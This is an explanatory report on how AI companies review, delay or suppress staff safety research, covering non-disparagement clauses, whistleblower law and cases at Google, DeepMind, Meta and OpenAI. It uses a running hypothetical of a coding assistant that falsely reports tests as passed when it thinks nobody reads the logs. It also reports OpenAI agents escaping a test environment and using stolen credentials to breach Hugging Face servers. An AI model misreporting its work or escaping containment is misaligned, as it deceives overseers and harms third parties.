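# Company review, dual affiliations and disclaimers in AI safety research

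## What is prepublication review, and why do companies do it?

In prepublication review, an employer or sponsor examines a manuscript before release and can change, delay or block it. Intelligence agencies review the memoirs of former officers, drug makers review papers from the hospitals that run their trials, and AI companies (firms that develop advanced AI models, also called labs) review what their own researchers write. In AI, the practice matters most for safety research, which studies whether AI systems cause harm, whether people can misuse them, and whether they act against their developers' or users' intentions. Employees of AI companies do a large share of this research, often on their own company's products.

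Universities that take company money have long had to decide how much power a reviewer should have. UT System's *Publication Clause Checklist for Sponsored Research Agreements and Clinical Trial Agreements* tells University of Texas staff to replace the words "approve" and "consent" in a sponsor's draft contract with "review". The sponsor then can't block publication, but it gets perhaps 10 to 60 days to comment and remove its own confidential information, and another 30 to 90 days if it needs to file a patent. The Ohio Administrative Code (2025) allows sponsors of university research up to 120 days to comment, provided that the contract doesn't require the author to accept their comments.

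US export law has a similar test. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule on *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* exempts open research from export controls. A sponsor can review the research before publication without ending the exemption only if it is protecting patents, with no more than a temporary delay, or checking that its own proprietary information hasn't been inadvertently included. Any broader right of review will probably end the exemption, according to the Ohio Attorney General's *Publication Rights*. An employee of an AI company generally has none of these protections. Her employer can refuse publication outright, and how often it does so depends on its internal rules and the people applying them.

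### One finding, from experiment to paper

Suppose a researcher at an AI company studies the company's coding assistant, a program that writes and tests software for customers. She runs it on 300 tasks and finds that in 18 of them, when there are signs that nobody will read the logs, it reports that tests passed although it never ran them.

Before any review, someone chooses which question to study. If a researcher's manager gives the computing time to another project, there will be no finding to review, and rules about publication won't reveal the loss.

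The researcher writes an internal memo and starts to settle on wording, such as whether to say the assistant "fabricates test results" or "sometimes misreports test status". Colleagues ask for more runs, which is fair because 18 in 300 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4 to 9 percent, but the runs take a few weeks. Her manager then decides whether she may spend a month turning the memo into a paper that outsiders can follow. If the manager would rather have her work on the next model, the paper is never written, even though nobody has refused to let her publish it.

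If she does write the paper, the draft goes to lawyers, security staff and the communications team. The lawyers look for customer data and for sentences that a plaintiff could quote. Security staff look at the prompts that trigger the behaviour and at anything that reveals how the company trains its models. The communications team looks at the title, abstract and publication date, and may ask her to wait until after a product launch. A two-week hold can delay the paper by half a year if it makes her miss a conference deadline. When the paper is released, the company also decides whether to release her code and data with it and whether to announce the result.

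People have separate words for the things that can happen along this path, and they are easy to muddle.

An embargo is a fixed period during which nobody may release a finished paper, such as a 90-day hold on her draft while engineers repair the assistant. A redaction removes specific information from a document that the company otherwise publishes. For example, the company might publish her paper with the 6 percent figure but without the prompts. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a 2026 proposal for testing how easily users can talk models out of their safeguards, takes this approach by recommending that aggregate scores be public and that only affected organisations and authorised reviewers see the detailed evidence.

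Selective publication occurs when a study's findings affect its chance of release, whatever the motive. Suppose a company runs 40 safety studies, of which 20 are reassuring and 20 are troubling. Staff publish 16 of the reassuring studies and 8 of the troubling ones, perhaps because the troubling ones need more checking and staff run out of time. Outsiders see 24 papers, two-thirds of them reassuring, although only half of the studies were. Suppression is the deliberate withholding of a finding because it is unwelcome, as when an executive stops the coding paper because customers might leave. Suppression always produces selective publication, which can also happen without it.

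### Good reasons for review

Companies review papers partly for reasons that universities already accept. According to UIDP, a body in which universities and companies work out common contract terms, companies are concerned about confidential information they supplied and about the timing of patents, since a company can lose its patent by publishing too early. In the coding example, explaining why the assistant misreports its tests might well require describing the training method. Privacy is an equally clear reason for review. If the researcher first noticed the problem in customers' logs, the paper can't print those logs.

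The strongest and best-documented reason to delay publication is to avoid giving attackers a list of unfixed security flaws. When Anthropic described the software vulnerabilities that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found, it withheld the details of more than 99 percent of them because they had not yet been patched. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of those vulnerabilities, about one in eight.

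Anthropic does publish proof that the withheld findings exist. Its public ledger holds 7,349 hashes, each a short string computed from the details of one finding. Nobody can work out the flaw from the string, but once Anthropic reveals the details, anyone can recompute the string and check that it matches. The commitment dates come from the company's own records, so outsiders have to trust Anthropic on those. A finding that Anthropic later withdraws stays in the ledger, marked as withdrawn.

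Companies also review papers for scientific quality, and this reason is probably more common than critics allow. A premature alarm about a model can mislead the public and make the next alarm easier to ignore. Another reason, specific to AI, is that a test loses its value once its questions are public, because developers may train the next model on them, deliberately or not. Sometimes work also goes unpublished because people are busy. The 2025 forum post *On closed-door AI safety research*, whose author questioned current and former staff at several labs, attributes most unpublished safety work to mundane causes like this, such as the effort of writing to a high standard and the low prestige of engineering-heavy results.

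Legal risk is harder to classify. A company can reasonably ask its lawyers whether a paper breaches a contract. But lawyers also worry about true statements that would help someone sue, and readers who might have been harmed want those statements published. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that workshop participants suggested safe-harbour rules to protect companies that disclose risks early. They thought that without such protection, companies may have strong reasons to suppress information that others need.

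### The argument over hazardous findings

Most of the literature on withholding results that would help attackers responds to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, a text generator. The AI company announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released it in stages, because people might use the full model to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics drew on arguments from computer security that attackers will find the thing anyway, defenders need to study it, and secrecy is a poor defence. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model to make the point.

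Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether those arguments carry over. Their framework weighs how much a publication helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have learned the result anyway or lack the skill to apply it. They gain most if they can use the result but could not have discovered it themselves. Defenders gain if a fix exists, people will work on it, and it can spread easily.

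Software flaws do well on this test, since a patch often takes weeks and then installs itself over the internet. Many AI misuses do badly. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a gang that faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The gang exploited people's trust in a familiar voice, which no patch can fix. They concluded, tentatively, that publishing AI research does more harm than good for security in a significant fraction of cases. One of the factors they considered has since shifted against openness, because attackers now need less skill to use what they read. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could turn publicly known flaws, not yet widely patched, into working attacks.

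Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues add in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that a company can always publish later but can't undo publication. This is a good reason for caution under uncertainty, but the argument is weaker than it seems, because delay also does harm that later publication can't undo. For example, customers keep relying on the coding assistant in the meantime. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy also does harm by excluding outside researchers who could have found flaws.

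On the other side, *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) draws on the history of computer security, where companies once attacked people who reported flaws and clear disclosure procedures grew out of those fights. AI developers are at a similar early stage, and some have told researchers to redact parts of their findings. Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and civil society groups, favors publishing as openly as possible in most cases. For the rest, it offers intermediate options, such as announcing the release date in advance or waiting until a rival group is about to publish the same thing.

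These arguments apply to less safety research than people sometimes assume. Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about deliberate misuse, and they set aside the other benefits of openness, such as letting outsiders hold labs to account. Under their framework, the two parts of the coding finding call for different treatment. The prompts that trigger the behaviour might help someone sabotage a customer's software, so there's a case for withholding them until engineers fix the problem. The 6 percent figure would barely help an attacker, while customers can act on it the same day by checking the logs. The hazard argument therefore supports a redaction here, and perhaps an embargo on the prompts, but not withholding the whole finding.

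### Reasons that serve only the company, and why they are hard to spot

The most obvious self-serving reason for review is to avoid bad publicity. Companies may also want to avoid embarrassment over an unsolved problem. A paper that describes a flaw and its fix makes the company look competent, but describing only the flaw invites the question of why the product is on sale. *On closed-door AI safety research* reports that a former policy researcher at OpenAI said publishing a problem there without a solution had become much harder. The post also lists two subtler motives. A fix may exist but cost too much, so publishing it would draw attention to the company's failure to use it. Or the company may want to keep a safety technique from rivals because it is a selling point. The post gives no proof that AI labs withhold safety methods for this second reason, but it cites an interview study by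 Sandhaus and colleagues, which found that self-driving car companies kept crash data to themselves partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive edge.

Suppose the company refuses to release the coding paper, and the reviewer writes that the results are preliminary and the prompts could help attackers. Both statements are true, but they would also be true if the real worry was next month's launch. The rule against raising problems without solutions also has an innocent explanation, since an editor might reasonably think a policy paper with no recommendation is half finished. Several people review a draft, and they may want the same outcome for different reasons, so there may be no single motive. The forum post's author was confident that labs keep some safety research internal but much less confident about why, which seems right.

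Some clues help show whether a company's stated reason for withholding a paper is the real one. A reason that applies only to the prompts doesn't explain why the whole paper was withheld. A real embargo has an end date, or at least a condition for ending. The stated reason also looks weak if the company publishes reassuring studies that contain the same kind of detail. Usually only insiders can make these checks, because outsiders don't know that the paper exists. Partnership on AI warns of the resulting danger that a company will present a release policy as a matter of responsibility while using it to protect intellectual property.

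### Why safety findings are a special case

When a company funds university research, the university usually employs the researcher and can turn down the funding if the sponsor demands a veto over publication. Inside an AI company, the same organisation pays the researcher's salary, decides her next project and supplies her computing power. It also owns the system she studies, along with the logs and internal versions that anyone would need to repeat the work. Her findings may harm the company.

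When a paper goes unpublished, other research is unlikely to fill the gap. Interviews with people who build safety tests, in *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), suggest that companies' internal safety evaluations often draw on user logs and staff attempts to break the model, and that companies rarely document these practices for outsiders. Even published work gets few independent checks. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for a replication, an outside audit or an external test of the central claim in ten alignment papers and found none. This was a small pilot coded by one person, and its margin of error allows for a rate as high as 28 percent, but even at that rate such checks would be uncommon.

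Delay in publishing a flaw is acceptable elsewhere because the people who find it are independent of its owner and control the publication date. For example, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) recounts how the company's researchers used Claude to find an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, sent it to the scheme's designers in June and published it on 28 July. When the flaw is in a company's own model, the finders work for the owner, so no one outside the company sets a deadline for publication.

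Navaie proposes documenting each decision to withhold material. A committee would record who could misuse the material, how bad the harm would be, whether redaction would be enough, what level of access applies, and when to review the decision. A public log would show that a restriction exists, what kind of material it covers and who signed it, and outsiders could appeal. Navaie warns that without a procedure like this, an exception for hazardous information can become "a cover for selective opacity".

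This is a proposal, and its most important gap here is that it doesn't always require outside review. The committee must include an outside expert, but a company may substitute its own safety team where the relevant knowledge is proprietary. A named external reviewer is required only for higher-stakes claims, such as the claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk. The coding finding is bad news about a product and doesn't claim that any method works, so it would probably not count as higher-stakes, and the company's own staff could fill every seat.

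## What rules do AI companies set for staff publications, and what enforces them?

AI companies publish very little about how they review their own researchers' papers. Most of what outsiders know comes from employees who spoke to reporters, usually anonymously and usually because a decision had upset them. Employees whose papers passed review easily have little reason to contact reporters. The reporting is therefore fairly good evidence of what powers companies have, but poor evidence of how often they use them.

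### Google's "sensitive topics" review

Google's rules are the best documented. The company had long checked papers for problems such as leaked trade secrets, and in 2020 it added another review for certain subjects. Reuters revealed the change that December, citing internal web pages, correspondence and interviews. According to the Reuters report, carried by Insurance Journal as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), three employees said the policy began in June.

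Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing topics such as face analysis, sentiment analysis, or sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. The list covered dozens of subjects, including the oil industry, China, Israel, COVID-19, religion, self-driving vehicles, systems that recommend content, and bias in Google's own services, which is a central part of safety research. Google explained in internal guidance that seemingly inoffensive projects were increasingly raising "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues", and a university would accept all of these except the reputational ones as grounds for review.

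The consultation came before the research, so it could stop a study before there were any results to leak. Reuters could document only later cases, in which reviewers had asked for changes to an existing paper, and it found at least three.

One paper was about recommendation systems like the one YouTube uses to choose videos. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding that this didn't mean hiding from the real challenges. The draft had raised concerns that such systems can promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. The published version described how the systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content, and the authors removed every reference to Google products. It also didn't credit Google researchers, for reasons Reuters couldn't determine.

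In another paper, on understanding foreign languages, the authors softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate after reviewers asked them to, according to one source. The third paper showed that AI models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. Clearing the paper took more than 100 emails between researchers and reviewers. Google published it after the authors cut a discussion of how this reproduction might infringe copyright or break European privacy law.

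Readers lost less in the Harry Potter paper, which kept its technical finding and left enough for a lawyer to work out what was missing. Reviewers seem to have changed the message of the recommendation paper.

Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI work, said the company had produced more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year, among more than 1,000 projects. If all three cases fell within those 200, they would make up 1.5 percent. That is a minimum, because Reuters knew only about the cases its sources described, and it excludes studies that nobody started. Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, warned of "a serious problem of censorship" if a paper could be stopped for reasons unrelated to its scientific quality. Google declined to comment on the report. Earlier that month, during the dispute over the researcher Timnit Gebru's exit, Dean had said the company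 was improving its review because too many checks can become cumbersome.

Google promised changes two months later. According to BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021), Maggie Johnson, the research unit's chief operating officer, told staff in a recorded meeting that teams were trying out a questionnaire to assess each project's risk. She said that most papers would need no extra vetting and that the questionnaire would be in use by the end of June. Google confirmed in its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) that it had updated its review process "to increase consistency and transparency". Outsiders can't easily tell whether the list of sensitive topics got shorter.

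### Google DeepMind's embargo

Google DeepMind, the London-based lab that Google bought in 2014, had a reputation for open research. The company says its publication policy changed after its 2023 merger with Google Brain, Google's other main AI research group. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported on the new policy, drawing on seven current and former DeepMind scientists who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

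Google DeepMind's new rules included a six-month embargo on papers that the Financial Times identified as "strategic" work on generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code). Researchers also needed several approvals before publishing, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* describes the embargo as lasting up to six months, so six months may have been the maximum rather than the standard wait. Some papers were never published.

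The scientists described three kinds of paper that DeepMind held back. Some gave away how Google builds its Gemini models, and any company protects its methods. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* notes that papers showing Gemini doing worse than a rival were also held back, which is selective publication. DeepMind also blocked work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, reportedly to avoid looking hostile.

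Together, the last two restrictions discourage comparison with competitors, whether or not the result favours Google. Suppose the researcher with the coding assistant worked at DeepMind and also tested a competitor's product. If the competitor's product misreported tests in 2 percent of tasks, against 6 percent for her own company's assistant, the comparison would embarrass Google. If the competitor's rate were 12 percent, publishing it might look like an attack. The easiest way through review would be to drop the comparison, and then nobody outside the company could tell whether 6 percent is unusually high.

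DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed but said it still shares a lot of research, which it has to balance against strategic and competitive interests. A person close to the lab told the Financial Times that it doesn't block papers on security vulnerabilities, and publishes them after giving the affected company a chance to fix the flaw. That contradicts at least part of the scientists' account, and neither side has released documents that would settle the disagreement.

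Outside critics worried mostly about the pace of science. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI startup Iris.ai, doubted that DeepMind would now release something like AlphaFold, its protein-structure system, so readily. The worry for safety research is narrower. A paper on a general method for detecting deception might be unaffected, while one that applies the method to Gemini could count as strategic. The embargo does the most harm where models change fast, since a company may have replaced the model after six months. It also harms researchers, who build careers on publications. One scientist told the Financial Times that being unable to publish is "a career killer", and for some it was the direct reason for leaving.

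### Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft

Meta tightened its review later in 2025, requiring its Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR) to go through an additional review before publishing, according to Huang and Weinberg's *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir*. The Decoder reported in *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* that some employees thought the change limited their scientific freedom. Yann LeCun, Meta's best-known AI scientist, considered stepping down that September, partly because Meta had named someone else chief scientist of its new superintelligence group.

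According to heise online's *FAIR*, Meta's motive was to have the lab's scientists spend more effort on products and less on publishing results that rivals could also use. A Meta spokesperson replied that "we have not prevented researchers from publishing". Both this statement and the employees' accounts could be true, since an additional review can delay a paper without anyone refusing permission.

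OpenAI has described its general approach to publishing but has not published a procedure. When it launched in 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. In its 2018 charter, it said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing, and sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. The charter implies that a safety paper should be easier to publish than one on how to build a stronger model. The public evidence on whether it is easier is thin and disputed. It consists of the former policy researcher's complaint about problems without solutions and a later quarrel over the company's economic research.

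Anthropic similarly said in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it generally doesn't publish research on making models more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up the field. It has not made public who decides whether a given safety paper is published, or on what grounds. Even less is public about how Microsoft reviews papers, though it runs one of the largest corporate research divisions in the world.

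For all of these companies, outsiders don't know who makes the final decision on a paper, whether reviewers face a deadline, whether authors can appeal, or whether anyone records the reasons for a refusal. University contracts with sponsors usually specify at least the review deadline. No AI company has published how many papers it has refused, and without that number outsiders could learn little about actual practice even from detailed rules.

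### Non-disclosure terms

AI companies can enforce their internal review rules mainly because researchers sign non-disclosure agreements when they join. These agreements forbid employees to share confidential information, which at an AI company covers nearly everything a safety researcher works with, including unreleased results, customers' logs, internal model versions and training methods. The duty usually continues after the researcher leaves. Under US copyright law, the employer also normally owns papers that staff write as part of their jobs.

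A company can therefore stop a paper by refusing to approve it. If the coding researcher posted her manuscript online anyway, she would probably breach her contract and infringe her employer's copyright. The company would rarely need to sue, because it can dismiss her. In California, as in most of the United States, private employers can generally dismiss staff without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is legal. The constitutional right to free speech wouldn't protect her, because it restrains the government, not private employers.

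People argue about how far confidentiality extends and about a different kind of clause that companies sometimes place next to it, but few object to confidentiality itself.

### Non-disparagement terms

A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even if it reveals nothing confidential. A former employee may breach one by writing "I think this company is careless about safety." For research, the agreement matters most after employees leave, when the company can no longer dismiss them and they might otherwise comment freely on its published papers.

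In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit documents for departing staff contained a lifelong ban on criticising the company and forbade signatories to mention that the ban existed. Staff who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, which was a share in the company's profits that they had already earned. Equity was a large part of staff pay, and the company controlled when people could sell it. In some cases departing staff had seven days to decide.

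Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left over safety concerns, declined to sign an agreement giving up his right to criticise his former employer. He estimated that the equity he stood to lose made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. Most people will not give up that much money to keep that right.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision and that it embarrassed him. Vox then published company documents, some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and that it was releasing them from the non-disparagement clause, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other. Even if OpenAI never used the equity provision, the threat had probably kept people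 quiet.

Anthropic had a smaller version of the same problem. That July, its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms, and said the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. In October 2024 Anthropic updated its published safety policy to promise that no such clause would stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly or disclosing that the clause exists.

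Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left Google DeepMind in October 2026 over the company's growing involvement in military AI. She told the BBC that she had decided to ignore a clause that in principle barred her from criticising Google for life. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), a short summary of other outlets' reporting, her case prompted colleagues in Britain to check their own contracts, and some found similar terms.

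The Washington Post then examined one of the contracts. The ban continued after employment and had no end date, according to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026). Dozens of employees joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, and some posted emoji alluding to George Orwell's *1984*. In *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, Wilkins (2026) quotes a staff member who argued that the public often has no other way to learn about harms from the technology. The number of people covered by the lifetime clause is not public.

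Google replied that it doesn't enforce such restrictions on former employees and has no plans to, and it pointed to internal channels for raising concerns. Its new contracts no longer extend the ban beyond employment. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* notes that Google had not updated the old contracts, and quotes an employee on why the clause stays: "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people."

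The staff have the stronger argument. A spokesperson's assurance protects them less than deleting the clause would, because later management could change its mind and a cautious lawyer will base advice on the text the client signed. If Google really doesn't intend to use the clause, it would lose almost nothing by releasing people from it, as OpenAI did by letter in 2024. Google's lawyers may simply be slow to change old contracts. Even then, the reported change covers only the period after employment, so it would change nothing for current staff.

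### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. None of the reported reasons involves a paper, but the case is the clearest recent example of a company enforcing its information rules against safety staff. The two sides disagree about what those rules were.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

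An OpenAI spokesperson said the three researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The company also described a pattern of misconduct. After the researchers went public, it repeated that a thorough investigation had found breaches of "clear policies" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, according to Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), but gave no specifics.

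The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni, whose cases differ, answered on 8 October with an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him, in person and not in writing, that the company no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote on social media. According to the letter, the investigation was unprecedented, internal policies "were being developed in real time", and he made every effort to follow them as they stood.

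Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department did not, and the executive's messages appeared alongside her own on her screen. She accidentally opened a sensitive one and, by her account, told the executive within minutes.

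Balesni had been working with other AI companies on joint commitments to keep models monitorable, meaning that people can still catch signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. He said he removed sensitive details before sharing material, kept his managers informed, and understood that senior leaders supported the work. He believes OpenAI fired all three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

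The three also denied leaking to The Information, which published an article on 1 September about whether people could still monitor OpenAI's Astra model. They said the article undermined their own work on limits across companies.

Both sides agree that Korbak talked to METR, Balesni shared material outside the company, and Wang opened the email. They disagree about whether the three had permission and about OpenAI's motive. Both could be partly right about permission, because a general rule against sharing sensitive information can be clear even if nobody has written down how it applies to an outside investigator the company invited in. Their accounts of the motive conflict directly. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident, but Korbak says the company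 told him that METR was the reason.

Outsiders can't resolve this, since OpenAI has not released its investigation and the researchers may not know everything in it. OpenAI may also have honest reasons for saying little, such as privacy or the risk of a lawsuit. The evidence so far does not show that the company punished the researchers for the safety work itself. One of the researchers' fears was that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext for ending its work with METR. That had not happened by mid-November, when the company named METR among four outside groups that would assess it from within.

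Korbak and colleagues wrote that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, everyone has to guess what is allowed. Whoever is right in the dispute, researchers who are unsure of the rules will probably share less than they are allowed to, and may leave an awkward comparison out of a draft before any reviewer sees it. The three asked OpenAI to spell out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. That would also help the company if its complaint is that people broke the rules.

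### What whistleblower law protects

Several laws limit what a company can do to an employee who reports wrongdoing or danger, and a contract can't remove these protections. The laws differ in whom they cover, what they let people report and who may receive the report.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of developers of the largest AI models whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate |
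| California's general whistleblower law | Employees in any industry | A suspected breach of law | Government agencies, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate |
| US securities rules | Anyone with relevant information | A possible breach of securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Workers, including contractors and former staff | Breaches of EU law in listed fields | An internal channel or a public authority, and the public under certain conditions |
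| UK Employment Rights Act | Workers, including former staff | Crimes, breaches of legal duty, dangers to health or safety, and cover-ups | The employer or a regulator, and the press under stricter conditions |

SB 53 is the only one of these laws written specifically for AI companies, and its threshold is high. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also arise in certain ways, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons or evading its developer's control. The largest developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who files a report. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her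 anyway.

Securities rules forbid companies to use confidentiality agreements to obstruct reports to the SEC. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements broke these rules by requiring staff to seek its consent before disclosing information to federal regulators. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

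Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced a wider federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. It would protect people who report AI security flaws or dangers to public safety, even when what they report breaks no existing law, and would stop companies from making staff sign those rights away. The bill had not become law by the end of 2025, and it will lapse if it is still pending when the new Congress convenes in January 2027.

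### Why protection for reporting is not a right to publish

These laws fit most safety research poorly. The coding assistant's false test reports are worth knowing about, but the harm is nowhere near 50 deaths, so SB 53 doesn't protect the researcher who discloses them. If her company advertised the assistant as reliable, she might reasonably suspect that it had broken consumer law. California's general statute would then protect her if she told a regulator, but not if she posted the paper online.

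Protection under California's SB 53 depends on who receives a disclosure as well as on its topic. METR is neither a government authority nor Korbak's manager, so the law doesn't obviously cover what he told it. The same goes for Balesni's contacts at other companies. The law's list of recipients omits outside evaluators and fellow researchers, the people best able to check a safety finding.

Under the EU directive, a worker can go public if she has reported a breach and nobody took appropriate action in time, usually within three months, or if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public. In Britain, a contract term is void to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure, so Google's lifetime clause couldn't stop a former employee from properly reporting a danger to health. But as Radar Digital points out, that doesn't protect every public criticism. Liguori's objection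 to military work was at least partly to a business decision that may be entirely lawful, and the law is much less likely to protect that kind of criticism.

A whistleblower needs only a reasonable belief and enough detail for an investigator to follow up, whereas a scientific paper needs the data, the method and usually the code, so that others can try to prove it wrong. No whistleblower law obliges a company to release these, approve a manuscript or give a researcher time to write one, so someone who reports a flaw and keeps her job may still be unable to publish her findings.

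The 2024 open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, signed by current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, comes closest to proposing a right to publish. The signatories asked companies not to retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. They accepted that staff should protect trade secrets and, where an adequate anonymous channel exists, go public only as a last resort. That makes sense for an emergency, but staff still need the company's permission to publish ordinary findings, like the one about the coding assistant.

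California's SB 53 exempts AI company employees' reports of dangers from the state's public records law. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of these reports in anonymous, aggregated form, so the public may learn how many employees reported a danger without learning what any of them found.

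## Which findings are said to have been blocked, softened or delayed?

Most of what outsiders know about particular findings comes from five disputes since 2020: two at Google, two at OpenAI and one at Meta. In each, people who worked at the company described limits on what staff could study or publish, and in four the company disputed their account. The cases vary widely in how much anyone can check. Google confirms that it refused one of the papers, but no one has named a paper in either OpenAI case.

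### Timnit Gebru and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots"

In 2020 Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team. That autumn she and six co-authors, four of them also at Google, wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) describes the draft's four criticisms. Training the models uses a lot of energy. The training text is too large for anyone to check properly for racist or abusive material. Work on the models takes money and effort away from systems that might actually understand language. And because the models' output reads so well, people can use it to fool others.

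The paper contained no new experiments. Kahn (2020), in *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher may have come down to this*, pointed out that many of the criticisms had already been published, some of them in OpenAI's paper on its GPT-3 model. But Google had money at stake because it used a language model called BERT in its search engine and rented out the chips that BERT ran best on.

In late November, Google told Gebru to either retract the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces an email from each side. Gebru wrote that she had told public relations and policy staff about the paper before starting it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment. After two months, her manager's manager called a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract it by the following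 week. She asked who had objected and what she could change. By her account, Google offered only to let her manager read her a confidential document and wouldn't tell her who had contributed to it.

Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI work, told staff that the authors had shared the paper one day before the conference deadline, although Google requires two weeks for review, and had submitted it without waiting for feedback. Reviewers then found that it ignored too much relevant research, including work on making models more energy-efficient and less biased. Dean wrote that he and Megan Kacholia, a vice president, had made the decision. He added that Google had approved dozens of earlier papers by Gebru and her Google co-authors.

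Both sides agree that the paper was approved but dispute whether that approval was enough. Gebru told the Los Angeles Times (*Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity*, 2020) that her manager had approved it. Emily Bender, a University of Washington linguist and the paper's first author, also says it cleared Google's approval step before submission, in the slides for a later talk (*On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, 2022). Dean acknowledged in his email that someone had approved it. As for Google's usual practice, Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

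Dean's scientific objection had some substance. The draft cited an estimate that one method of developing a language model would emit 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In 2021, Google researchers, including Dean, recalculated the figure at about 3 tonnes. But that work did not exist when the draft was written in 2020. The draft had 128 references, and MIT Technology Review found that it mentioned several efforts to cut energy use and measure bias but described them as inadequate.

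Authors can usually add missing research to a paper quickly, and the conference didn't need the final text until 22 January 2021. Concern about quality also doesn't easily explain the demand to remove Google employees' names, because removing names doesn't fix a paper that ignores relevant research. Removing them would, however, have distanced Google from the paper. Google might have wanted that because it thought the work was poor, or because criticism of language models does more damage when it comes from Google's own staff.

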